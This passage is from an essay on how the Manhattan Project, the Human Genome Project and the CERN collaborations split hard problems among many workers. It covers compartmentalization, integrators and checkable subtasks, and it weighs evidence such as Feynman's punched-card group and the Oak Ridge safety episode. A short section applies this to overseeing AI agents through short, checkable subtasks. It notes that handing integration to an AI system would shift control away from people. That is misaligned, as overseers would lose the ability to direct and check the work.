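# How big science projects divided hard problems, and who understood the whole

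## What the projects divided, and the terms needed to describe it

The Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the particle-physics collaborations at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, are among the largest scientific projects on record. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The Human Genome Project worked out the sequence of most human DNA, and two collaborations at CERN discovered the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s. The people in charge divided the work among thousands of others, most of whom saw only a small part of it. These histories bear on whether anyone must understand the whole of a problem that is too large for one person to solve.

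Who understood the whole depends largely on what "understand" means and on which person in a project lacks the understanding. A few terms help separate these questions, and a family dinner can illustrate them.

### The terms

Suppose a woman plans a surprise dinner for her father's seventieth birthday. Twenty guests are coming, she has one oven, and she cannot bake. Her brother will roast the lamb, a neighbour will make the cake and a cousin will fetch chairs. This is a *division of labour*, the splitting of a job among people or machines, regardless of how much the people know about the rest of the job. Adam Smith gave the classic account in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, which opens *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, and estimated that ten men who shared them out could make 48,000 pins a day. Alone and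 untrained, each would have made fewer than twenty, perhaps not even one. Smith attributed the gain to both "division and combination". He also observed that a small trade like this fits into a single workshop, so a man who ground the points could presumably see the finished pins.

*Compartmentalization* is a rule that withholds from workers anything they don't need to know for their own task. For example, a daughter planning a party might ask a neighbour for a cake without mentioning the party, because the neighbour talks too much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, imposed such a rule on most of his workforce, with the motto "Stick to your knitting!"

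The neighbour's job is to bring a cake for twenty, without nuts, by five o'clock. This is a *subtask*, a bounded piece of a larger problem with a stated result to return. The *decomposition* is the way the daughter divided the dinner into subtasks. She divided it by dish, but she could have divided it by kind of work, with one person shopping, another cooking and a third serving. The food would have been the same, but the helpers would have had to agree on different things. An *interface* is what the people working on two parts must agree on so that the parts fit together. In a dinner divided by dish, the main interface is who has the oven, and when.

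The computer science paper *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1971) shows most clearly how much can depend on the way a problem is divided. It uses a small program that makes an index as its example. For each line of text, the program produces every version that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and then lists all the versions in alphabetical order. Parnas divided this program in two ways into "modules", by which he meant work assignments for programmers. One division followed the steps of the processing, which were to read the lines, shift the words, sort, and print. In the other, each module contained a design decision hidden from the other modules, such as how the computer stores the lines in memory.

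The two divisions could produce identical programs, instruction for instruction. But changing how the lines are stored would affect every module in the step-by-step division and only one in the alternative. The step-by-step division also required the programmers to design some complicated shared tables together before they could work separately, and a reader could understand the result only as a whole. Parnas called it his "subjective judgment" that his alternative avoids this last problem. He also admitted that a good programmer could write the entire program in a week or two, so the example is more an illustration than a test. Still, it shows that how much each worker must know about the rest depends partly on the decomposition, not only on the problem.

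Parnas called his approach information hiding, which sounds like compartmentalization but has a different aim. The brother is free to ask whether the neighbour bakes with butter or oil, but he doesn't need to know, and if she changes her mind he doesn't have to redo anything.

How the work is divided also affects how much of it a mishap destroys. Course notes from the University of Colorado on *The Architecture of Complexity*, a chapter by the economist Herbert Simon, summarise his parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both build watches of a thousand parts and have to put the work down whenever the telephone rings. Tempus then starts again from scratch. Hora builds groups of ten parts and combines them, ten at a time, into larger groups, so he loses only the group he is working on. If the telephone rings on average once in every hundred parts, Tempus will finish a watch about once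 in 23,000 attempts, while Hora will complete a group of ten nine times out of ten. But Hora has to make 111 assemblies for each watch, where Tempus makes one.

An *integrator* is a person, group or program that joins the parts, notices when they clash, and changes the decomposition so that they fit. The daughter acts as an integrator when she learns that the lamb and the cake both need the oven at four and asks for the cake to be baked in the morning. A helper who only carries the finished dishes to the table is not an integrator. Smith described a similar role for "philosophers", whose trade is to observe everything and who can therefore combine things that lie far apart. But in the same passage he wrote that philosophy itself splits into branches, each with its own specialists. If the observers specialise too, it is again unclear who sees the whole.

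The daughter has *global understanding*, which means she knows how the parts affect one another and the goal, without necessarily knowing each in full detail. She could not explain why a sponge cake rises, but she knows that if her father's train comes in an hour early, the guests must arrive sooner, the lamb must go in the oven sooner, and the chairs are unaffected.

A subtask is *checkable* if judging whether its result is right takes much less work than producing it. The cousin spends an hour collecting twenty chairs, and the daughter counts them in a few seconds. The seating plan is not checkable, because she will not know whether it was a good one until the guests have spent an evening next to each other. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* records that the genome project's goal for finished sequence was 99.99% accuracy, which allows one error in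 ten thousand letters of DNA. A checkable subtask needs a standard like this, so that the checker knows what to measure, and the measuring must also take much less work than producing the result.

### Four kinds of not knowing

People often complain that nobody understands the whole of a large project. The complaint can describe at least four situations, which need different remedies.

A worker may not know what the work is for, just as the neighbour can bake an excellent cake without knowing there is a party. In *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, Gosling (2010) writes that many of the project's workers learned the purpose of their work only when they heard radio reports of the Hiroshima bombing. This doesn't show whether anyone above them understood the project, since the daughter fully understands her dinner even though she has told the neighbour nothing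 about it.

A planner can have global understanding without knowing the details, and people who manage specialists usually do not know them all. The daughter does not need the recipe, only the few facts in it that affect other people, such as the hour the cake needs in the oven. Trouble starts when a detail she has left to the neighbour turns out to affect other people too. For example, this cake may have to cool for three hours before anyone can ice it, and nobody has told her.

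A different difficulty arises when the checker cannot judge the result. An uncle brings wild mushrooms he has picked. The daughter knows how they fit into the menu, but she cannot tell whether they are safe to eat. Neither explaining the party to the uncle nor making a better plan will help her. She needs a second person who knows mushrooms, or a test, or else she must leave them out.

There may also be nobody who understands the whole. Suppose the daughter leaves the planning to a shared list, where each helper writes down a dish without reading the other entries. The brother and the neighbour both plan to use the oven at four, so dinner is late, even though each subtask is sound on its own and every helper knows about the party. The remedy is an integrator, or a rule for booking the oven that prevents such clashes in advance.

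Work can succeed even if no one understands the whole of it. Smith's other famous example is a labourer's woollen coat, which takes a shepherd, a wool-sorter, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and many others, including the miners and smiths whose work produced the shepherd's shears. He describes no one who plans the coat. But the trades that made it had generations to settle what a spinner must hand to a weaver, and each buyer along the way could probably judge the quality of what they bought. The people who built the first atomic bombs had about three years, and many of the things they had to hand to one another did not yet exist.

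### The three projects

The Manhattan Project aimed to make an atomic bomb in time to use it in the Second World War. The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and appointed Groves in September, and President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December. These dates come from *The Manhattan Project*, a summary by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. A civilian agency took over on 1 January 1947, according to *The Manhattan District Formed*, a short history of the handover. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's personnel records to find that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb in all. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, had a couple of thousand at most. Gosling puts the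 spending at about $2.2 billion. Groves divided the work by site and by method: plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium by several rival processes, reactors at Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, and university laboratories from Columbia to Berkeley did research. The work on each plant was divided too. For the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, one company handled design and construction, another ran the plant, several more made the equipment, and Berkeley supplied experimental data. One interface between the sites was the amount of fissionable material that a bomb would need. When Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that it would take three times more than earlier estimates, Groves agreed to double the electromagnetic plant. Groves was responsible for joining the work of the whole project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, for joining the work there.

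The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. Its main goal was to produce the first sequence of the human genome, meaning the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. It involved thousands of researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries and cost roughly $3 billion, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from NHGRI, the US institute that led the American health agencies' part in it. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, describes early American plans for 10 to 20 centres, each with a discrete task such as mapping a single chromosome. The centres did eventually divide the chromosomes among themselves. Five of them sequenced most of the genome, and the Sanger Centre in Cambridge, England, did almost a third, according to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?*. The work had to be divided further because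 no machine can read a human chromosome from end to end. The centres read fragments, and computers then matched the end of one fragment to the beginning of the next, which *Beyond the Human Genome Project* likens to a jigsaw puzzle. Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI, led the consortium in practice, but software did much of the joining. The April 2003 sequence covered 92% of the genome and had fewer than 400 gaps, which another consortium filled by 2022.

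ATLAS and CMS are two collaborations at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a ring that smashes protons together. Each runs a detector of the same name to study the basic constituents of matter and the forces between them. By CERN's timeline, both submitted their first formal proposals in 1992, the laboratory's council approved the collider in December 1994, and the first run of collisions for physics came in 2009. They announced the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. On 26 June 2026, ATLAS recorded the last proton collisions before a major upgrade, and the upgraded collider should start in 2030, according to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *The High-Luminosity era at the LHC* (2026). ATLAS (2024) counted about 6,000 active members in May 2024, 2,889 of them scientific authors, from 185 institutions in 42 countries. CMS's *Collaboration* lists over 6,000 members from 286 institutes. Institutes around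 the world designed and built pieces of the detectors and sent them to CERN for final assembly. The Max Planck Institute in Munich worked on ATLAS's muon system, part of the apparatus that measures particles' energy, and the innermost track detector. The data analysis is divided differently, with small groups usually choosing the questions that interest them, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. An elected Spokesperson has overall responsibility for the experiment, a Technical Coordinator monitors its technical side, and the collaboration reviews every result before publication.

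### Short tasks for AI systems

Whether hard problems can be divided has become a practical question for people who supervise AI systems. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Someone who leaves an agent to work for days may be in the daughter's position with the mushrooms when the result arrives. Some researchers hope that people can stay in charge by giving AI systems short, checkable subtasks and keeping the overall goal for themselves. A related proposal, *factored cognition*, would solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who do not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a version in which each task takes 15 minutes. Both approaches work only if hard problems can be divided this way. Some may not divide into pieces that are both short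 and checkable. Others may divide well enough but still need an integrator who understands the whole. If that integrator is also an AI system, people will still control the pieces but will have handed over the job of deciding what they are.

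## Compartmentalization: work done without knowing its purpose

After the war, General Groves explained why he had kept most Manhattan Project workers from knowing what they were building. Several scientists had objected in writing at the time, so the project offers some evidence on how well people work when they know only their own task.

### Groves's rule

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", though he also wanted each man to know everything his own job required. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own part of the research but not about operations elsewhere, and production workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford had no idea what their product was for. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview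 (2006)*, the chemist Bill Wilcox recalled that at Oak Ridge he could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of prison.

Groves compartmentalized work mainly for security. In a passage of his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he explained that intelligence services learn a lot by combining scattered facts from the press. To prevent this, the wartime Office of Censorship asked newspapers and radio stations to avoid a list of terms such as "atomic energy". The list included decoys such as "yttrium" to hide which words mattered. Groves agreed reluctantly, because editors could infer from the request that the government was interested. The same worry applies to employees, since a spy has to recruit many of them if each holds only one small piece.

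Groves also claimed in the memoir that the rule improved efficiency by keeping people focused on their own jobs, and that it reminded everyone that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy scientific curiosity. He had previously overseen the construction of the Pentagon, where a plumber could fit the pipes without knowing who would use the rooms. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical components of the project. This may be why he saw little reason for scientists to discuss the other components.

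The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what each person needs to know. To decide well, a manager must understand the person's task and anything elsewhere in the project that might affect it.

### The objections of Szilard and Condon

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he helped Einstein write the letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. He opposed secrecy between colleagues on the same project, but not all secrecy. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he argued in 1939 that Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris should hold back their results on fission.

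In 1942 Szilard was working at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Arthur Compton directed research on producing plutonium. On 3 September, two weeks before the army put Groves in charge, Szilard sent Compton a memorandum about a shortage of uranium metal. Szilard (1942) reported that the existing electrical equipment could make at most 125 pounds a day, and that another process had a larger capacity but gave impure metal that might catch fire. Acting on a hunch, and slightly beyond his authority, he had asked a beryllium manufacturer to try its own method on uranium. The first experiments looked promising, but nobody clearly had the authority to deal with the company. The job fell partly to the technological division, which Szilard headed, and partly to the chemical division under Samuel Allison, while a third man was looking after all materials "in a general sort of way".

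As a remedy, Szilard proposed "a sort of dual organization". The laboratory would keep its four divisions but also set up small "task forces", each responsible for a single job that cut across them. The person in charge of each job would have to know every aspect of it and put it ahead of all his other duties, and nobody should take on more than one. In the same way, the daughter planning the dinner could leave her brother with the lamb and the neighbour with the cake, and ask a third person to look after the oven.

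This memorandum came before Groves's rule and was more about unclear authority than secrecy. Szilard complained about secrecy more directly in an undated draft to Compton from around the same time. He still lacked full clearance, so he was not allowed to discuss one of his own proposals with Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, two of his oldest friends. He blamed the project's slow pace partly on "the diffusion of responsibility" among the organisations involved, and thought the war would probably end before the bomb was ready. Germany did surrender two months before the first test, but Japan was still fighting when the bomb was ready.

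Compton wanted a cleaner division of labour. On 22 October he told Szilard that engineers would be fully responsible for designing the reactors, and that each type of reactor would have a physicist as "sponsor" to bring them plans, data and calculations. He hoped Szilard would sponsor a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth. Szilard wanted to prepare the designs himself, with a few engineers and draftsmen under him. *Aide Memoir* (Szilard, 1942) records that on 26 October Compton told Szilard that this would not work, that his presence made it very difficult to organise the collaboration between physicists and engineers, and that he should leave the laboratory within 48 hours. Szilard also learned that he had supposedly disrupted the work of an executive committee he had not known existed.

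Szilard wrote this account from memory and in his own defence, and the quarrel was probably as much about him as about how to organise a laboratory. He did stay in Chicago, though on the margins of the project. That month Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General calling Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. Compton intervened with a hasty telegram, so Groves did not send the letter.

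Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, objected to compartmentalization. He came to Los Alamos in 1943 as Oppenheimer's deputy and resigned on 26 April, after less than six weeks. Seidel writes that Condon expected security to prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project, with which the laboratory had to coordinate. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed matters with Compton, although their laboratories depended on each other.

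Condon had another reason besides security, writing in his letter that he would be more useful to the war effort in his old job. He spent the rest of the war as a consultant on uranium separation at Berkeley, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon*. He thought it impossible to run a laboratory under Groves's rule, but apparently he could work under it as a specialist.

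Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, observe that the project's scale and need for security favoured rigid separation, while the scientific nature of the work favoured an open community. Oppenheimer sought a compromise. In June 1943 he wrote a policy on sharing information, which Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, places between the free exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's need-to-know rule. Scientists at Los Alamos could hear about one another's work, for example at a weekly colloquium. But the soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines and most of the people at Oak Ridge still knew nothing about the bomb.

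### Safety rules at Oak Ridge

This ignorance could be dangerous. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls that the staff at Oak Ridge were learning to purify uranium and to measure how much of it was uranium 235, the kind the bomb required. Los Alamos sent them instructions for the measurement, but they never got it right. Feynman's colleague Emilio Segrè asked to go and see what they were doing. The army refused at first, because its policy was to keep information about Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium in solution. They told him they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, and he asked whether it would explode.

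The army had considered the danger at Oak Ridge. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, or that slow neutrons do this much more effectively. Far less uranium could therefore start a reaction in water, and the radiation could kill people nearby. Every physicist at Los Alamos knew this, but none had seen how Oak Ridge stored its uranium.

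Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, one group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. The physicist who was supposed to deliver the results caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found the situation even worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, in another room.

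The remedies were easy, since the staff only had to space out the boxes and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But Feynman's military escort told him that the colonel wanted him to explain only what to do, not how neutrons work. Feynman replied that the staff could not obey the rules unless they understood the reasons for them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to say in case of trouble, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless its conditions were met. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes, and let him explain.

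The people at Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign their plants. A few months later, two engineers showed Feynman the blueprints for a new plant, in which no single stuck valve was supposed to let uranium accumulate. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had pointed to a real fault. Feynman tells this as a story about luck, but it also supports his argument, because the engineers could trace pipes that he could not, and by then they knew what they had to prevent.

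Feynman exaggerated when he said that people cannot obey rules they do not understand. Most of us throw out old chicken without knowing any microbiology. But a rule covers only the situations its author has thought of. If Feynman had only told the staff how many boxes they could keep in a room, they could have obeyed the limit in two adjoining rooms and still have had too much uranium near their shared wall. The staff were also still designing the plant, so they were bound to encounter arrangements that nobody at Los Alamos had seen.

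The staff needed to understand how neutrons behave, but they did not need to know that the uranium was for a bomb. Knowing that alone would not have made the tank any safer. The same physics explained both the danger and the weapon, which was awkward for the security officers.

Groves's rule entitled people to whatever they needed to know for their jobs, so he could fairly have answered that the officers at Oak Ridge had applied it badly. They did so because they did not know about neutrons in water either, and could not have realised that the staff needed this information.

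### The computing group

Feynman's other case concerns the speed of work at Los Alamos, where theoretical physicists simulated how the bomb would behave using IBM punched-card machines, which companies normally used for their accounts. Operators carried decks of cards between machines that each did one operation, such as adding or multiplying the numbers on the cards. After about a dozen such steps, the simulation had advanced by one small interval of time, and the operators began the next cycle. Most of them belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit for recruits with technical skills, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

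According to Feynman, the group had finished only three problems in nine months when he took it over. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave the operators a lecture on what the calculations were for and what the numbers meant. He recalled a "Complete transformation!" The operators began working at night without supervision, improved the procedure, and invented several of the programs the group used. They finished the next nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

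Two articles from Los Alamos National Laboratory provide a check on these figures. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, writes that the group finished eight problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, gives a rate of less than one problem a month before the lecture, and twelve problems from April to July 1945. That later rate matches the one Feynman remembered. But eight problems in the first nine months is far more than the three he remembered, and it reduces the improvement from ninefold to a little over threefold.

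Even this smaller improvement had several possible causes. One was a change of supervisor. Stanley Frankel, who had started the operation with Eldred Nelson, had become so absorbed in making the machines do clever things that, in Feynman's words, he "wasn't supervising anybody". Lewis adds that Frankel reportedly got on badly with the operators. The laboratory moved him to another group in January 1945, and Feynman began supervising the calculations. The group might well have sped up under an attentive supervisor it liked, even without learning any secrets.

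The machines had also improved. The original ones could not divide, so the operators looked up a reciprocal in a separate deck of cards and multiplied by it. In November 1944 the group began using machines IBM had built specially for Los Alamos. These could multiply three numbers at once, and two of them could divide. The new machines had been running for some months before output rose, so they do not explain why it rose when it did, but the slow problems of 1944 were mostly done on slower equipment.

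The largest change was that the operators started to run up to three problems at once. Before that, most of the other machines had stood idle while one deck was in the multiplier. The operators gave each problem cards of a different colour and sent the decks round one behind the other. Feynman explained to a colleague that this did not make any single problem go faster. But it let the group finish more problems, and running three at once could account for nearly all of a threefold increase in output.

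This does not necessarily count against Feynman's explanation. According to Lewis, the operators devised the coloured decks themselves, after they learned what they were working on. If the lecture gave them a reason to look for improvements, it raised output partly through the coloured decks. But anyone in the room could see the idle machines, and sending a second deck through them required no knowledge of bombs, so a good supervisor could have proposed it to operators who did not know the purpose of their work.

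Another of their inventions depended more on understanding the calculation. Shortly before the first bomb test, the laboratory needed one result in about a month. Feynman told the group to stop work on all other problems, then left for three days after his wife died. He returned to find the operators using cards of several colours to correct errors, which he at first mistook for work on the other problems. They had noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and spread a little further in each later cycle. So they recalculated a small deck of ten cards around the error, which ran faster than the full deck of fifty and could catch up with it. They finished in time. The pattern is easier to notice if you know that neighbouring cards describe neighbouring parts of the same object, though someone who saw the cards as meaningless numbers might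 have noticed it too.

The date of the lecture is also uncertain. Archer puts it "probably in March 1945", a month in which the group completed no simulations. If Archer chose that date partly because output was low, the later rise is not independent evidence that the lecture worked. Feynman's account also omits Naomi Livesay and Eleanor Ewing, and describes the operators as unsupervised until he arrived. Livesay, a mathematician and one of very few experts in the scientific use of these machines, programmed them and trained and supervised about twenty operators. Ewing joined as her assistant in 1944.

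The lecture probably helped, since people who had heard it went on to invent better methods and work extra hours, but it is impossible to say how much. The operators learned from it that they were helping to fight the war, which may have made them keener, and also what the numbers stood for, which may have made them better at finding and correcting mistakes.

### Work that succeeded without an explanation

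Some groups did very well without any such lecture, including one that did the same calculation as the punched-card operators. In March 1944, before the IBM machines had arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure for them with the laboratory's hand-computing group, mostly women, who used mechanical desk calculators. Each woman performed a single operation, such as adding, multiplying, or cubing the number on an index card, and passed her result to the next. Feynman recalled that this was much faster than having everyone do all the steps, and that it reached the speed he and his colleagues had predicted for the machines. When the machines came, he set up a race between them and the group. The two sides were nearly level for two days, until the women began to tire.

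According to Lewis, nobody officially told the hand-computing group what its work was for. Some members were married to the physicists and may have guessed, but they did not need to know. Archer describes the forms that Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, drew up for them. A form for averaging two numbers, for instance, had a row saying where to find the first number, a row for the second, a row for their sum, and a row for half the sum. Frankel had to understand the calculation well enough to break it into these steps, and the others could then do their part by following the form. The group ran its more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked results along the way.

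The line of women was therefore just as uninformed as the punched-card operators, yet it was fast, so ignorance of the purpose cannot by itself explain why the punched-card group was slow. But the women had a narrower job. They briefly tested a procedure that others had designed and were watching closely for errors. The punched-card operators had to keep complicated machinery running around the clock for more than a year, and they had many more opportunities to improve the way they worked.

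The largest group of uninformed workers operated the calutrons, the machines in the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge that separated uranium 235 from ordinary uranium. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women ran the 1,152 machines. Many had just left high school. At Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had developed the calutron, everyone who ran one had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, a history by the plant, quotes a Berkeley veteran who called it "more or less an act of faith" that other people could do the job. Gladys Owens, an operator, remembered sixty years later that a man told her training class he could not say what they would be doing. "I can only tell you how to do it," he said, adding that God would have to help them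 if the enemy got it first.

The operators sat at panels and turned knobs to keep the meters at the readings they had been given. The plant later processed partly enriched uranium, which would have changed the readings, so engineers altered the meters to keep the correct reading the same. The operators did not have to learn anything new. At first each woman looked after one panel, but later one woman could manage up to four.

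Lantero (2018), in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, reports that the women beat a group of scientists in a contest to see who could run the machines better. When something went wrong, the scientists kept adjusting the dials and wanted to find the cause, while the women called a supervisor. This is the best support for Groves's claim that people work more efficiently when they keep to their own jobs. But people at the plant had good reason to enjoy telling the story, and Lantero doesn't give either side's output or the length of the contest.

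The contest is also weak evidence on whether scientists should have behaved differently at Berkeley. Someone who investigates every odd reading on an experimental machine may discover how to build a better one, but the same habit wastes uranium and time when more than a thousand machines are in production. Gosling writes that in late 1943 the plant's tanks leaked, welds failed, circuits broke down and operators made frequent errors. The plant needed engineers who understood the machines to fix these problems.

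The women who operated the calutrons and the people who stored the green solution both worked at Oak Ridge, and neither group knew what the uranium was for. An operator could see on a meter when something went wrong with her calutron, and a supervisor who knew more was close by. Nothing about the tank of green solution showed that it was dangerous, and nobody at the plant would have known what to look for. Withholding the purpose of the work did little harm where the planners had foreseen what could go wrong and given the workers a way to notice it.

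Compartmentalization harmed the workers in ways that production figures do not show. Several operators recalled colleagues who had asked too many questions and then disappeared from their jobs. Ruth Huddleston had no chance to decide whether to help build the bomb, because Groves's rule kept the purpose of her work from her. She was at work when she heard about Hiroshima. She was glad at first, because her boyfriend would be coming home, but then she thought of the dead and did not like the idea "that I had a part in it".

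### Spies and congressmen

The rule was meant mainly to protect secrets, and it had mixed success. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Feynman knew Fuchs from the dormitory and borrowed his car when his own wife died. He later learned that Fuchs had used it to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, also spied for the Soviet Union.

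In Groves's defense, all three worked at the site where Oppenheimer had relaxed the rule, and a stricter policy might have limited what Hall and Fuchs learned about other people's work. But Fuchs did theoretical calculations for the bomb's design, so he would have needed to know much of what he betrayed even under the strictest rule. The rule worked better against Greenglass, who made parts and could pass on only rough sketches and descriptions.

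George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, got around the rule in a different way. His job monitoring radiation gave him access to much of the site, because checking a plant for radiation requires going into many buildings, just as Feynman had to look on both sides of the wall. People whose work connects the parts of a project need to know about several of them, which makes them especially valuable to a spy.

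Compartmentalization limits what a spy can learn, but it does not identify the spy. Groves relied on background checks and surveillance for that, and he directed some of this effort at Szilard, who was not a spy. In June 1943 his security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard because they had found nothing. Groves insisted that they continue "despite the barrenness of the results", because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. He was right that a spy needs very few contacts, as Fuchs met his courier only a handful of times.

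Groves wanted to hide the project from Congress as well as from the Soviet Union. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could have cut the funding or forced a public debate. Germany probably could not have stopped the work even if it had known about it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel wrote to the Secretary of War to complain that he could not get any information. He had heard that scientists were "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the result could keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to strike out the project's budget and make the rumours public. The secretary told him nothing, and Engel eventually gave way.

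Engel's letter shows that the secret had begun to leak, and others had heard something too. Early in 1945 seven visiting Indian scientists asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers tried to find out who had told them about it, they said they had worked it out for themselves, as any technically trained person could have. Still, neither they nor Engel seem to have learned much about the bomb itself. Keeping hundreds of thousands of workers ignorant probably helped, because workers who did not know their plant's purpose could not reveal it to a congressman or a visitor. Their ignorance gave much less protection against the Soviet Union, whose agents included people whose jobs required that knowledge.

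## The integrator: who held the Manhattan Project together

Groves's rule kept most people on the project from seeing how their work affected anyone else's, so a few people had to keep track of those effects. The daughter planning her father's dinner does at least four jobs as its integrator. She notices connections that are nobody's responsibility, changes how the work is divided when the parts do not fit, carries knowledge from one helper to another, and settles their conflicts. On the Manhattan Project, several people shared these jobs. Oppenheimer is the most famous of them, and many of his colleagues believed he knew everything that happened at Los Alamos, but some of the project's worst troubles surprised him and everyone else.

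### Noticing connections

In the spring of 1944 Oak Ridge had two large plants for enriching uranium, and both were in trouble. The electromagnetic plant, where the calutron operators worked, was producing too little. The other, which would force uranium as a gas through porous barriers, was not yet running. Late in April Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about a third process, thermal diffusion. According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Philip Abelson, a scientist working for the Navy, was building a small plant at the Philadelphia Naval Yard that used it. In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound sits in a tall column between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter uranium 235 gathers near the hot wall and rises. The process enriched uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer suggested that the product would still be useful as feed for the electromagnetic plant.

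Groves did not know how far the Navy had got because President Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army program and excluded the Navy from its deliberations, not because of Groves's own rule. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, and his deputy James Conant did know about Abelson's work. They had received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and concluded that thermal diffusion would take too long to contribute much. Reviewers early in 1943 favoured expanding it, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, the process with the barriers. They all judged thermal diffusion as a rival to the other processes, and it was a weak one. Oppenheimer instead asked whether it could do the first part of the enrichment and leave the rest to the calutrons.

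Groves sent a group to Philadelphia, then gave an engineering firm ninety days from 27 September to bring into operation a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. The new plant could take its steam from the nearly finished power station for the gaseous diffusion plant. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) dates Oppenheimer's suggestion to June rather than April, but agrees on its importance. The project's leaders had been running the processes in competition and now began to combine them. By February 1945 a committee at Oak Ridge had worked out what looked like the best order: thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the calutrons.

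Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos relied on others to enrich its uranium. This may have helped, because he had no enrichment process of his own to defend and cared only about how much uranium 235 arrived.

That spring Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, was worrying about how an aircraft would deliver the bomb. On 19 May Parsons (1944) wrote to Groves that the project's isolation "imposes a duty on those connected with it", since officers elsewhere could not raise problems about a weapon they had never heard of. On an ordinary weapons project, other people would probably have been handling many of the questions about delivery already, and Parsons wrote that one might assume the same here.

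Outsiders sometimes noticed problems that the staff had neglected. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, describes the visits of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, which began in December 1943. By then the physicists had so many small production problems that they had neglected the study of fission itself, which made some important quantities hard to predict. Bohr's interest prompted new experiments that answered several of these questions. Hawkins, a philosopher on the laboratory's staff, wrote its official history in 1946, so he knew the people well and had reasons to be kind to them.

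### Changing the decomposition

Gosling lists four original divisions at Los Alamos: theoretical physics, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance. One of the main interfaces between them was the number of stray neutrons a bomb could tolerate. The laboratory first planned a gun-type plutonium bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium at another. If a stray neutron started the chain reaction before the pieces came together, the bomb would fizzle.

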